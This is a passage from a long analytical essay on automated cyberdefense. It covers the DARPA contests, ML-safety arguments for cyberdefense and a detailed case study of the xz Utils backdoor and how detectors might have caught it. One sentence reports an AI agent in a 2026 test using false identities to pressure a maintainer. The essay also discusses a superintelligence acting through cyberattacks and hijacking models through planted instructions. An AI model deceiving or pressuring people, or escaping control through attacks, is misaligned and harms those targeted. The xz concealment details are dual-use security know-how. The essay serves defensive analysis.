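The next day Mayhem entered DEF CON's capture-the-flag tournament, in which teams of people at the hacking conference attack each other's programs and defend their own. The organisers had adopted the Cyber Grand Challenge's format so that a machine could play. Mike Walker, who ran the challenge for DARPA, predicted that Mayhem would come last, and it did. LegitBS's *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016) gives it 72,047 points, compared with 73,368 for the team above it and 113,555 for the winner, Carnegie Mellon's PPP. Mayhem had been ahead of some human teams at various times.

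The narrow gap at the bottom may be weak evidence about skill, because this format gave points for programs that nobody attacked. Better evidence comes from Brumley, who also mentored PPP. He recalls that its members suspected that a certain line of code was vulnerable but could not work out how to exploit it. Mayhem produced an exploit, which required keeping track of more program branches than a person could manage.

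Shellphish had qualified too, and let Mechanical Phish play alongside its human players. The system started its own searches from the inputs they typed while exploring a program, which took it deeper into the code than it could get alone. More than half of the vulnerabilities the combined team found came from the machine building on human input. The team finished tenth of fifteen.

### What did not carry over

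Very little of this was machine learning. Neither Brumley nor Shoshitaishvili and colleagues describe any model trained on data. A fuzzer such as AFL adapts as it runs, but it starts afresh on the next program. People had written everything else in advance. Mechanical Phish had a fixed list of crash types it could exploit, with methods for each. If an exploit required using some other function first to arrange memory, the system depended on the fuzzer having happened to do so. Brumley points out that such machines look only for the kinds of flaws people programmed them to find.

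Bug finding was the part that worked best on ordinary software. In a separate study, Brumley's group ran Mayhem on 37,391 programs from Debian, a version of Linux, and found 13,875 bugs. Mayhem turned 250 of these into exploits that opened a command shell. The Pentagon later gave ForAllSecure a $45 million contract to look for bugs in military software, according to SoS-VO's *This Bot Hunts Software Bugs for the Pentagon*, a digest of a press report. By then Brumley was presenting Mayhem as an aid to human experts.

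The contest's patching methods did not transfer well to real software. Inserting code into a binary moves everything after it, so the patching tool has to correct every address that points there and leave ordinary numbers alone. But a binary does not label which numbers are addresses. The value 134,512,899 could be a location in memory or an account balance, and a wrong guess breaks the program. Contest binaries were small, self-contained and mostly compiled without optimisation, which made guessing easier. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues did not think their tool was suitable for large real-world programs. Each contest program also came with a generator that could produce thousands of tests of correct behaviour, and the referee used these to judge patches. Maintainers of real software usually have far less evidence for judging a patch, and they need a change to the source code that they can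 read and maintain.

Shoshitaishvili and colleagues compare the contest to DARPA's first race for driverless cars, which was held in a desert with vehicles that would have done badly in a city. DARPA did not announce a successor, the AI Cyber Challenge, until 2023. Technical obstacles probably explain much of the seven-year gap. Modelling hundreds of system calls would have taken a lot of tedious work, and other problems, such as choosing which paths to explore in a large program, needed advances that nobody had yet made. In 2016 researchers already had tools that repaired source code, and some of the repairs matched the developers' own, but the tools were unreliable. By 2023 language models offered another way to write such repairs, which gave DARPA something new to test.

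## Why machine learning safety agendas took up cyberdefense, 2021–2022

Between DARPA's two contests, cyberdefense gained supporters whose main worry was AI itself. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) listed problems for machine learning (ML) researchers to work on. Nicholas Carlini, who found the FreeBSD flaw in 2026, co-wrote the paper with three others.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" grouped research problems under robustness (making models withstand attacks and unusual events), monitoring (spotting hazards), alignment (giving models the right goals) and *systemic safety* (reducing hazards in the setting where people build and use AI systems). It placed cybersecurity under systemic safety, along with a proposal to help political leaders make better decisions.

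Under this grouping, building a malware detector counts as systemic safety, while keeping attackers from fooling it counts as robustness. In their discussion of robustness, Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a detector fails if attackers can change their behaviour to get past it, and that defences were struggling to keep pace with attacks. They still recommend building detectors. In one of the two papers they cite on detecting intruders, Sommer and Paxson explain why machine learning is badly suited to the task.

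Dan Hendrycks, the lead author, explained the paper's tone in comments for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research. He hoped that more than a third of ML researchers would eventually work on safety, and he thought interesting problems would persuade them better than philosophy would. The paper therefore avoids the term "artificial general intelligence" and mostly hints at *existential risks*, dangers that could permanently limit humanity's potential.

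Two texts from 2022 discuss these risks more openly. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gives three reasons for using machine learning in cyberdefense. Hendrycks also co-wrote a post on open problems for the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many readers already took such risks seriously. The post repeats the three reasons and adds one about superintelligence.

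### Hijacked systems

1. AI systems run alongside ordinary software, which has vulnerabilities.
2. By exploiting these, an attacker can take control of what an AI system does.
3. An AI system under an attacker's control is dangerous, however good the goals its developers gave it.
4. Machine learning can help defenders remove the vulnerabilities or catch the attacker.

Therefore, work on cyberdefense makes AI systems safer.

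Even if the driving model in a fleet of driverless lorries never makes a mistake, an attacker who controls the server that assigns destinations can send every lorry to the same bridge. Hendrycks concludes in the forum post that alignment will matter very little if people or other AI systems can hack an aligned system. That conclusion is too strong, because many break-ins let the intruder read files or crash a machine but not control the system, and a hijacked system can do only what its abilities and permissions allow. The case for cyberdefense still holds if some break-ins are more harmful than that.

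The fourth premise is the most open to doubt, because even a good defensive tool does nothing until somebody installs it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI*, defenders often fail to use even existing best practices because of the way organisations develop, deploy and manage their systems. Attackers can also hijack a language model by planting instructions in text that it reads. Repairing buffer overflows does not prevent this, because the attack doesn't depend on a flaw in the surrounding software.

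### Stolen models

1. Some AI models will be too dangerous to release, so their developers will keep them on private computers.
2. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it, and may be able to turn it to destructive ends.
3. Thieves would reach the weights through vulnerabilities in those computers.
4. Machine learning can help close this route.

Therefore, work on cyberdefense keeps dangerous models from spreading.

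Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that, unlike earlier weapons, a powerful AI system could be stolen by copying and pasting. In the forum post, Hendrycks suggests that the spread of advanced models may be worse than the spread of nuclear weapons. A stolen warhead is a single weapon, but a thief can run a stolen model on many machines at once and share copies while keeping the model. The owner probably cannot get it back.

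One successful theft is enough, so a defence that usually works may be inadequate. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines". If a defence works with probability *p*, its number of nines is

*k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*)

so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Suppose a developer faces 100 independent attempts at theft. With two nines, the chance of stopping all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With three nines it is 90%, and with four it is 99%. Real attempts are not independent, since a thief learns from failures, but the example shows why small improvements in an already good defence can be worth paying for.

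This argument is the most concrete of the four because it identifies which computers need protection and what would happen if the protection failed, but its third premise is doubtful. *Existential Cybersecurity Risks and AI*, a brainstorm published for feedback, lists preventing theft as the top priority but ranks insiders next, including employees who make a mistake or hold a grudge. A detector might notice an employee copying unusual amounts of data, but patching software does not stop someone who has permission to read the files.

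Even perfect protection against theft might only delay the spread of powerful AI systems, because, as Hendrycks concedes in the forum post, extreme or reckless actors may be able to develop their own. The value of preventing a theft then depends on how long that would take. If a rival is three months from building a similar model, preventing the theft delays the rival by three months.

### War between great powers

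1. Machine learning could make large cyberattacks reliable and automatic, including attacks on power grids.
2. Such attacks could cause political turbulence and conflict between great powers.
3. Countries in conflict would develop more devastating weapons, including AI weapons and AI systems that seek power.
4. Better defences would make cyberattacks less attractive.

Therefore, work on cyberdefense reduces existential risk.

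Hendrycks and colleagues support the first premise with an argument about costs. Security works largely by making attacks expensive, and hacking takes specialised skill. If someone could fine-tune a model (train it further) to hack, attackers might have many low-effort options. Suppose a successful attack is worth $50,000 and one attempt in ten succeeds. An attempt is then worth $5,000 on average, so nobody who cares only about money will spend $20,000 on one. If automation cuts the cost to $500, attacking becomes profitable. Defenders would have to reduce the success rate from 10% to below 1% to make it unprofitable again.

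In 2021 they called the severity of this risk speculative. Carlini's experiments with Firefox flaws have since made it less so.

The step from cyberattacks to war has much less support. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that cyberattacks could take down power grids, and cite an analysis of the 2007 attacks on Estonia. Those attacks disrupted the websites of banks, newspapers and government bodies, and no war followed. The Center for AI Safety's article attributes the limited number of attacks on critical infrastructure to restraint by states. If that is right, governments already decline to launch attacks they could carry out, and making those attacks harder may not change much.

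The same article also raises the possibility that AI will let non-state groups carry out large and sophisticated attacks. Such a group has less to fear from retaliation, and a government might blame a rival state for its attack. This seems a more likely route to an unwanted war than a deliberate attack by a state that has so far held back.

The fourth premise also depends on who gets the defences. If two rivals both protect their power grids, each has less to gain by attacking, but if only one does, it has less to fear from retaliation and may be more willing to attack. A defensive tool available to everyone would therefore support the argument better than one kept by a single country.

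### A superintelligence acting through computers

1. A superintelligent AI would need some means of influencing the world.
2. Cyberattacks would be among its fastest and most potent means.
3. Better defences would prevent or slow these attacks.

Therefore, work on cyberdefense limits what a superintelligence could do.

Hendrycks states only the second premise, in one sentence of the forum post, and leaves the others implicit. That premise is plausible because an AI system already runs on computers and would need people or robots to do anything physical. The third is questionable because the argument assumes an attacker more capable than the people who built the defences.

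In a passage on long-term strategy, Hendrycks and Mazeika propose removing vulnerabilities so that attacks take more resources, though they do not expect perfect security. They argue that this would make adversaries, including hypothetical strong AI systems, less likely to attack and their attacks less potent. It would help against such an AI if the AI had limited time or computing power, or if failed attempts exposed it. Whether hardened software would restrain such a system is a larger dispute.

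### "Clearly defensive" work

All three texts recommend restricting the research to clearly defensive work. Hendrycks and colleagues justify this by saying that there may be less of a "duality" between offensive and defensive security in the future. They do not explain this, but they presumably mean that attack research has traditionally helped defenders by showing them what to fix. If attackers gain an advantage, the same research might help them more than it helps defenders.

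In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika made the restriction more specific. They want researchers to build tools that are hard to repurpose for attack, such as threat detectors, and to avoid tools such as automated penetration testers. A penetration tester breaks into a system with the owner's permission to find its weak points, but attackers could use an automated one to break in without permission.

The 2021 proposals had been broader. They included:

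- detecting intruders, impersonators and malicious code that its author has disguised;
- learning how a program normally behaves and noticing when it sends network traffic that it should not;
- predicting the next phase of an attack, with the warnings judged by how early and accurate they are and how well they explain themselves;
- finding vulnerabilities in code and, eventually, writing the patches.

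The 2022 texts mention only detectors, firewalls and similar systems when they describe what advanced research could look like, but the forum post lists automatically finding and patching vulnerabilities as something researchers were already doing. Neither text explains how this work fits the restriction, and it is not obvious that it does.

| Tool | What a defender can do with it | What an attacker can do with it |
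|---|---|---|
| Intrusion or malware detector | Spot an attack | Rehearse an attack until the detector misses it |
| Patch writer, for flaws already known | Repair the flaw | Learn from published patches what to attack on machines without them |
| Flaw finder | See what needs repair | See what is open to attack |
| Generator of proofs of vulnerability | Discard false positives | Get a crash to develop into an exploit |
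| Automated penetration tester | See how far an intruder could get | Carry out the intrusion |

Detectors mainly help defenders, although an attacker can train a copy of one to practise on, as the attacker in Biggio's work did. Tools that write patches also mainly help defenders, since an attacker has no use for the repair and learns only what any published patch reveals. Tools that find flaws give both sides the same information. A proof of vulnerability is riskier, because defenders need it to weed out false positives and attackers can turn it into an exploit, as Mechanical Phish did.

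Whether a flaw finder does more good than harm therefore depends on how quickly people act on its results. Suppose a program has 100 undiscovered flaws, and attackers would have found and used five of them on their own. Someone then releases a tool that finds all 100. If attackers use half of the flaws left unpatched, defenders have to patch more than 90 in time to end up better off. If defenders patch 70, attackers use 15 flaws instead of five.

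Developers can improve these odds by giving a tool to maintainers first, scanning only code that somebody is ready to repair, and keeping the results private until the patch is out. These controls stop working once somebody steals the tool or builds an equivalent. *The Dual-Use Gap*, a short forum post, raises two questions that they leave open: who guarantees that the defending AI finds every route before the attacking AI does, and who guarantees that it defends everyone? A large company may get early access and have staff to act on the reports, while a volunteer who maintains a small library may have neither.

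So the restriction works for detectors and reasonably well for tools that write patches. It cannot cover tools that find flaws, at least as a rule about what kind of tool to build. General-purpose language models have made it harder to apply at all, because the same model can find a flaw, write the patch and write the exploit, depending on what its user asks for.

### Side effects on general capabilities

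Work meant to make AI safer can also make it more capable overall. Hendrycks and Mazeika call this a *capabilities externality* and want safety researchers to keep it small, because more capable models can do harm as well as good. Their test measures how much a method advances the safety goal and how much it improves something that tracks general ability, such as accuracy on a standard task.

Suppose a new method raises the share of flaws that a model repairs correctly from 40% to 60%. If the model's score on ordinary programming tasks stays the same, the method has improved safety in particular, but if that score rises by as much, the method may only have made the model better at programming in general.

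In the forum post's one sentence on cyberdefense, Hendrycks writes that much of the work is engineering and does not influence the underlying models. That is a fair description of most detectors, because a model that learns one company's network traffic is of little use for anything else.

Finding and repairing flaws does worse on the questionnaire that Hendrycks and Mazeika provide for judging such work. Its questions include whether the research advances tasks that ordinary AI research already pursues, whether it improves general skills such as reasoning and planning, whether people's general cognitive ability predicts their skill at the task, and whether safety improves as a result of other capabilities. For a model trained to understand and rewrite large programs, the answer to all four is probably yes. Hendrycks and colleagues had based their hopes for automatic patching on advances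 in code generation and code translation, neither of which was safety research.

In the forum post, Hendrycks also expected general improvements in models to help cyberdefense, because models that reason better and handle longer sequences would be better at analysing code and large files of machine instructions. Researchers could therefore keep the side effects small by leaving the training of better models to others and building defensive tools around whatever models exist, an approach Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend for safety research in general. The drawback is that defenders could not progress faster than the models do, and would get each improvement at about the same time as attackers with access to the same models.

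### Four criticisms

The forum post lists objections to each of its research areas, including four to cyberdefense, without answering them. Hendrycks and his co-author say they do not necessarily agree with all the objections.

Exploring the area before making large commitments was good advice for funders in 2022, when the evidence for learned detectors consisted largely of laboratory tests that made them look better than they were. The best objection is that delay is also harmful, since attackers will not wait for the exploration to finish. A prize contest is a reasonable compromise, because most of the money goes to systems that have already worked.

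**Funding will do good only if it strongly discourages work on attack capabilities.** The post calls such work "gain of function", a term from biology for experiments that give an organism new abilities, such as making a virus spread more easily. By this standard, the Cyber Grand Challenge was badly designed because it rewarded teams for breaking into each other's programs. Funders can reply that a contest can avoid rewarding exploits by asking only for a crash as proof of a vulnerability and giving more points for a patch. But someone could still turn the crash into an exploit afterwards, so the criticism retains some force against funding work on finding flaws, though little against funding detectors.

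Guarding a powerful AI system against theft can reduce risk, although one objection is that a system nobody knows how to make safe would be about as dangerous with its developer as with a thief. That objection covers only one kind of danger. A model that reliably does what it is told is much more dangerous in the hands of someone who wants to attack a power grid. Even if nobody fully controls the model, a thief is likely to test it less than its developer would and to remove any safeguards. A developer who expects thieves to catch up may also feel pressure to cut its own testing short.

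One objection is that particular models may need protection, but better security in general is not useful. It starts from the argument about war. If nuclear weapons pose little existential risk, a third world war probably poses little as well, and there is much less reason to prevent cyberattacks. Hendrycks and Mazeika would answer that a war could also speed up the development of AI weapons and other new weapons. That is possible, but it relies on the least supported part of their case.

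A better reply is that AI developers use much of the same software as everyone else. A flaw in a common operating system or library may also be present on the machines that hold a model's weights, and fixing it for everyone fixes it there too. This justifies some general work, especially on widely used code, but someone concerned only with existential risk should still start with the AI developers' own systems.

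### The ratings, and what has changed since

The agendas rate each problem from one to three on importance, neglectedness and tractability, to help researchers choose where they could make the most difference. Cyberdefense got the same scores in all three texts. Hendrycks and colleagues define the scores, and the forum post gives brief reasons.

| | Score | What the score means | Reason given in 2022 |
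|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 2 | Progress directly reduces risks from potential permanent catastrophes | Powerful systems should not reach reckless actors, but these may build their own |
| Neglectedness | 3 | Leading ML conferences consistently publish few related papers | Security researchers are short of computing power |
| Tractability | 3 | A large effort would be highly fruitful, with obvious easy gains | It applies machine learning and may need no new fundamental research |

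Cyberdefense was the only problem in the 2021 paper to score three for both neglectedness and tractability. In *X-Risk Analysis*, it was the only one of twelve problems to score three for tractability. The scores are rough judgements, as the texts say, and the reasons given for them are thin. A shortage of computing power, for example, might explain slow progress, but it does not show that few people are working on the problem.

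The neglectedness score is now out of date for finding and repairing flaws. DARPA began a second contest on this in 2023, and by 2026 Anthropic was using its most capable models to look for vulnerabilities. The 2021 paper defines neglect by the number of conference papers, which doesn't capture these efforts, but someone choosing a research topic would want to know about them.

Other parts of security may still be short of people. In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, Chaver lists problems she considers neglected: keeping models secret and unaltered, controlling who may use them and for what, verifying how people use computing power, and working safely with AI systems that nobody fully trusts. The list is her personal view, following what she calls a relatively shallow investigation for Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. She was looking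 specifically at the security of AI, so the absence of malware detectors and flaw finders from her list is only weak evidence that they aren't neglected. Their absence does fit the criticism that particular models need protection more than software in general does.

The tractability score has held up well for finding flaws, although the forum post predicted that progress would come from applying existing machine learning. In Carlini's Firefox experiments, a newer model wrote far more exploits than an earlier one, which shows how much depended on better models. For intrusion detection, a score of three looks high even by the standards of 2022. Axelsson had shown two decades earlier how low a detector's false alarm rate must be for it to be useful, and none of the three texts gives a rate that existing detectors had achieved or that new ones should aim for.

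The importance score is harder to check against events, because it depends on catastrophes that have not happened. Models that can write exploits make the first premise of the argument about war more credible, and they make a stolen model more useful to the thief. Both are reasons to rate cyberdefense higher than in 2022. But reckless actors may still be able to build their own systems, which was the reason for withholding the third point.

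## The xz Utils backdoor of 2024 as a test for automated defense

The 2021 agenda proposed using machine learning to detect malicious code that its author has disguised. In a well-documented case that came to light in March 2024, someone had added a *backdoor* to XZ Utils, a free set of data compression tools. A backdoor is a hidden function that gives access to whoever knows its secret trigger. The XZ Utils case was a *supply-chain attack*, which reaches its victims through software or build tools they trust. No automated defence stopped it. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Andres Freund (2024), who stressed that he was not a security researcher, reported finding the backdoor while investigating odd symptoms, including remote logins that took half a second longer than before.

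### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) begins in October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan sent a harmless patch to the xz mailing list. Lasse Collin, who designed the .xz file format with some help, ran the project as an unpaid hobby. Between April and June 2022, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained about slow progress and pressed him to hand over the project. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do, and that Jia Tan might take a bigger role.

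Many of the email addresses behind this pressure appear nowhere else online, even in leaked data. *Closing the Chain* (2025) treats Kumar and Ens as suspected sock puppets, false identities that make one person look like several. Jia Tan could change the code directly by the end of 2022 and built their first release in March 2023.

*Wolves in the Repository* (2025) suggests why an attacker would choose xz Utils. The project had a single developer, little traffic and about ten people active in its chat channel, yet systemd, which starts and manages services on many Linux machines, depended on it.

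### Where the code was hidden

On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added files to the project's repository, the public store of its source code and history. They looked like sample compressed files for testing, some of them deliberately corrupt. Compression software needs such files, and the project's notes had long explained that many were handmade and so had no source code. Two of the new files held most of the backdoor in scrambled form, but nothing in the repository would unpack them.

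The script that unpacked them was only in the release archive, the bundle of source files that Linux distributions such as Debian and Fedora download and compile. Jia Tan built and signed the archive for version 5.6.0 the next day. It contained an altered copy of a standard build script, `build-to-host.m4`, which extracted the hidden code and made the compiler include it in xz's library. Someone reading the repository would therefore have seen only what looked like test data. Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024), states in *xz backdoor* that the test files are harmless without the trigger code, which was never in the repository.

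The script did nothing unless someone was building a Debian or RPM package (the format Fedora uses) for 64-bit x86 Linux. Freund thought this was probably meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. The finished backdoor also ran only inside sshd, the OpenSSH server that lets administrators log in to a machine remotely, and it stayed inactive under some debugging tools.

OpenSSH does not use xz, but Debian and several other distributions had modified its server, sshd, to load a systemd library that loaded the xz library. Once loaded, the backdoor replaced a function that sshd uses to check login keys. According to Cox, the attacker could then run anything on the machine without logging in, by sending a hidden command at the start of a connection.

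### A true alarm that people explained away

With the backdoor installed, a failed login took 0.807 seconds instead of 0.299. The backdoor spent most of the extra time searching tables of function names in memory. Freund also saw errors from Valgrind, a tool that reports memory misuse. He published his findings on 29 March, 34 days after version 5.6.0 was released.

By then Debian's testing version and the Fedora 40 beta had included the backdoor, but most stable distributions had not. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used XZ Utils. The attack needed only the library's connection to sshd.

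Valgrind, an automated tool, had given a correct warning more than three weeks earlier, but the person everyone trusted to interpret it was Jia Tan, the attacker. Cox's timeline records that Valgrind errors began to appear in Red Hat's distributions on 4 March, in the function through which the backdoor started. On 8 March Jia Tan published a supposed fix as a distraction. The next day they replaced the two test files with versions that no longer caused the errors, saying that the originals contained random data and that the new ones would be easier to reproduce.

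### Warning signs in contributors' conduct

Defenders' earliest chance to detect the attack came in spring 2022, before there was any malicious code. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) uses xz as its motivating example for detecting threats from contributors' social behaviour as well as their code. Such a detector might have flagged several new accounts demanding a new maintainer and, in March 2023, Jia Tan redirecting the project's fuzzing reports to their own address.

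However, honest people do these things too. Users are often impatient, and many volunteer projects survive because a keen newcomer takes over from a tired maintainer. The newcomer then has good reason to redirect the bug reports. Jia Tan wrote more than 500 patches across several projects, and the early ones look legitimate.

Jia Tan's conduct misled people even after the attack was public. A few of Jia Tan's commits (recorded changes to the code) carried an unusual time zone, which looked like a clue. Alejandro Colomar (2024) checked these commits and concluded that the time zone was "a red herring". For example, Collin is recorded as the author of one of them, and Jia Tan only as the person who entered it. Tukaani, the project that hosts xz, gives mundane explanations for such oddities in its review notes, including one person entering a change in another's name with permission.

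AI may also make conduct easier to fake. A person needs a lot of patience to keep up several false identities for months, but in a 2026 test an AI agent used false identities to pressure a real maintainer.

### Fuzzing and static analysis

OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, was already testing xz. In July 2023 Jia Tan switched off one feature in those tests, saying it was incompatible with AddressSanitizer. The feature lets a program choose between versions of a function when it starts, and the backdoor later used it to take control. An alert for any reduction in test coverage would have flagged the change that day, but developers often disable tests for good reasons, and Jia Tan's explanation sounded plausible.

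Fuzzing would probably have missed the backdoor. A fuzzing harness for xz calls the library directly, but the backdoor did nothing outside sshd. Even inside sshd, the fuzzer would have had to guess the attacker's secret trigger. Fuzzers also mainly detect crashes, and a working backdoor need not cause one.

Static analysers could have examined the repository from 23 February, but an analyser for C code does not inspect compressed test files. A rule against unexplained binary files would flag almost every compression library. A more useful check, which a tool could easily do, would look for test files that no test uses. Freund noticed that this was true of the two files in version 5.6.0. The check would also flag old files that somebody forgot to delete, but a maintainer could deal with each of those in minutes. An attacker who knew about the check could defeat it by adding a test that opened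 the file.

Jia Tan also sabotaged a smaller safeguard on 28 February. When someone builds xz, a script compiles a small test program to check whether the machine supports Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program may do. Jia Tan put a subtle typo in the test program so that it never compiled and the script always left Landlock out. Compilation normally fails on machines without Landlock, so an alarm on every failure would be useless. Running the check on a machine known to have Landlock would have exposed the typo with hardly any false alarms.

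### Comparing archives, builds and signatures

Comparing the release archive with the repository would have revealed the extra build script on 24 February, the day of the release. That difference alone was not suspicious, because maintainers routinely add generated build files to an archive. A second check is needed to compare each added file with its standard published version. The altered script would have failed that check, but so would a harmless file from an older version of the build tools.

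Distributions can avoid the problem by building from the repository instead of the archive. Arch Linux switched to this for xz on 28 March, and the operating system Haiku did so two days later. If Debian and Fedora had already done this, the script that Jia Tan hid in the archive would never have run. An attacker could still put such a script in the repository, but any reviewer or tool could see it there. This was probably the easiest to adopt of the defences that existed in 2024 and would have stopped this attack.

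With *reproducible builds*, two parties compile the same source separately and check that the results match exactly. This can expose tampering with one party's build machine, but it would have revealed the xz backdoor only if one party had built from Jia Tan's archive and the other from the repository. If both had used the archive, they would have produced identical copies of the backdoor.

Signatures failed for a similar reason, since an authorised maintainer had signed the archive. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) suggests requiring signatures from two of three maintainers, but acknowledges that it analysed the attack only on paper and did not test a reconstruction. A project with two maintainers, one of them the attacker, would first have had to find a third. The second signer would also have to inspect the archive for the extra signature to add protection.

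### Watching what the program does

Behavioural monitoring, which Freund did by hand, could have caught the backdoor once distributions began installing it, from 26 February in Debian's development version. An automatic test could have flagged a login that took 2.7 times as long as before, but new versions of software are often slower for innocent reasons, and a more careful attacker would have made the search through memory faster. Version 5.6.0 also crashed on Gentoo, another distribution, because of a genuine bug in the function-selection feature. Gentoo's sshd did not load xz, so anyone investigating those crashes would have found the bug but not the backdoor.

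Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, look for behaviour that is harder to avoid. Their tool, Lily, fuzzes a new version of a program for ten minutes and records which types of system call each input causes. It raises an alarm when an input meets two conditions:

1. The set of system calls matches none of those that the new version makes on a collection of ordinary test inputs.
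2. The old version does not make the same set of calls on that input.

In 2011, attackers altered the file server vsFTPd so that anyone who entered ":)" as a username could open a command shell. That username makes the altered program request operating-system services that it does not request for other usernames and that the older version never requests. Comparing the request with those for other usernames filters out new features that the ordinary tests already use, and comparing it with the older version's requests filters out odd behaviour that was there before.

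Kokkonis and colleagues tested Lily on 13 backdoored and 432 safe commits, and on 50 backdoored and 50 safe releases, running each test 20 times. Lily detected 90% of the backdoored commits and 83% of the backdoored releases, with false alarms on 0.2% of safe commits and 4.3% of safe releases. A distribution that checked 10,000 releases, one of them backdoored, would get about 430 false alarms. These would be more manageable because Lily flags fewer than a dozen suspicious lines each time, so reviewers would need to read at most about 5,000 lines.

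Kokkonis and colleagues name three real attacks that Lily would probably have prevented, but xz is not one of them. To detect the xz backdoor, a tester would have had to fuzz sshd as Debian builds it, under the conditions that activated the backdoor, and then find the secret trigger. Kokkonis and colleagues also warn that attackers could bypass the automated tests, obstruct the fuzzer or poison the collection of ordinary inputs. A maintainer with Jia Tan's control over the fuzzing set-up would have been well placed to try.

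On 29 February, a developer proposed that systemd's library stop loading xz's library, as part of an effort to trim systemd's dependencies, and the systemd project accepted the change on 5 March. This would have cut the backdoor's only known route into sshd without anyone having to detect the backdoor. Cox's timeline mentions speculation that the proposal made the attacker hurry, which might explain the mistakes that gave the backdoor away.

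### Language models as backdoor hunters

Language models can look for a backdoor without its trigger by reading the code and checking whether a compression library has any reason to interfere with login keys. Their usefulness depends on how often they notice real backdoors and how often they report ones that don't exist.

*We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) describes BinaryAudit, a test of whether language models can find backdoors in compiled programs. The testers added backdoors to open-source network programs, including a web server and an SSH server, and compiled them. A model received only the binary and free tools for analysing it, and usually had to give the address of the function that contained the backdoor. In some tasks it received three binaries and had to say which had backdoors. The testers also included clean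 programs to measure false alarms.

The best model in the original test, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 49% of the detection tasks. Together, the models falsely reported a problem in 28% of their answers on clean programs. For example, Gemini 3 Pro described a backdoor in how one server read its settings, including a command that the source code never runs. Grabowski and colleagues think practical use would require a false positive rate below 0.001%.

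One failure resembles what happened to the Valgrind warning. The testers had added seven lines to dnsmasq, a program that assigns network addresses, so that it would run any command in a certain kind of network message. Claude Opus 4.6 found the function and detected that it ran shell commands. But it did not check where the commands came from, and it classified the function as a legitimate dnsmasq feature for running scripts.

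Quesma's results page for the test, *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, shows that models differ greatly in how often they raise false alarms. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview found 49% of the backdoors and flagged 17% of clean programs, while GPT-5.2-Codex at its highest setting found 46% and flagged no clean programs. The table uses an assumed rate of one backdoored item in 10,000.

| System and material | Backdoors found | False positive rate | False alarms per backdoor found |
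|---|---|---|---|
| Lily, commits | 90% | 0.2% | about 22 |
| Lily, releases | 83% | 4.3% | about 520 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, binaries | 49% | 17% | about 3,500 |
| The same model at the suggested limit | 49% | 0.001% | about 0.2 |

The table leaves out GPT-5.2-Codex because its false-alarm rate of zero comes from too small a test. BinaryAudit has 33 tasks, but showing with 95% confidence that a false-alarm rate is below 0.001% would take about 300,000 clean programs without a false alarm. The rows are also not directly comparable, because Lily compares two versions of a program and the language models saw only one.

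These backdoors were also much easier to find than xz's. The testers made no serious effort to disguise them and expected a skilled person to spot them fairly easily. But Quesma's list has no models released after early 2026, and later ones may do considerably better.

VirusTotal (2025), a malware-scanning service, reported a larger trial. On 18 October 2025 its language-model tool examined 9,981 Apple programs that the service had never seen before and called 164 malicious. More than 70 conventional antivirus engines together flagged 67. The company checked by hand and found that 30 files flagged by Microsoft's engine were harmless. VirusTotal was evaluating its own product, and nobody knew in advance which programs were malicious, so the trial does not show what share of them the tool caught. Detecting ordinary malware is also a different task from finding a few hidden lines in a trusted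 library.

A model might have had its best chance of catching the xz backdoor by reading the altered build script on the day of the release. The script was short and, for a build script, very strange. Defenders could sensibly ask a model to explain every file that appears only in a release archive, but neither BinaryAudit nor VirusTotal's trial tested this. Testing it on the xz archive now would prove little, because the models' training data probably includes accounts of the attack.

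### Planted code in the AI Cyber Challenge

The August 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge included the xz repository but did not test whether machines could have caught the backdoor. The news site Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* mentioned Jia Tan's attack when reporting the result.

According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the contest organisers used a version of xz from May 2025, long after Collin had cleaned up the project. They planted one flaw in it, a *use-after-free*, which is an ordinary programming error in which a program keeps using memory it has already given back. The competing systems searched source code for flaws they could trigger through a harness, so the contest did not cover a malicious script that existed only in a release archive.

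Other challenges did contain backdoors. Three of them, in the download tool curl, in systemd and in the Java library Commons Compress, included the string "flag", as targets in hacking competitions often do. Zhang and colleagues note that a system could repair them simply by deleting the code with this label, which no real attacker would leave.

Finding them was sometimes harder than repairing them. When Zhang and colleagues ran a conventional fuzzer on the challenges, it missed the backdoor in curl, which required input in a structured format, and the one in Commons Compress, which required input that met a mathematical condition. Competing systems triggered both, probably because language models could work out the required input from the code. This is progress on detecting hidden code, but it depends on the trigger being possible to work out by reading. No system triggered two other curl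 flaws that could be reached only through encryption or similar calculations. An attacker can also require a secret key that is nowhere in the code.

A fourth backdoor, in the document library Apache POI, was obfuscated, and nobody produced a valid patch for it. It crashed the Java virtual machine, the program that runs Java code, and such a crash gives little indication of where the fault is. Four planted backdoors are too few to estimate a detection rate, and the contest's scoring did not separate deliberate sabotage from honest mistakes. A maintainer needs to know the difference because sabotage requires more than a patch. Somebody must also remove the saboteur's access and check all their other contributions, as Collin did.

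### Package attacks since xz

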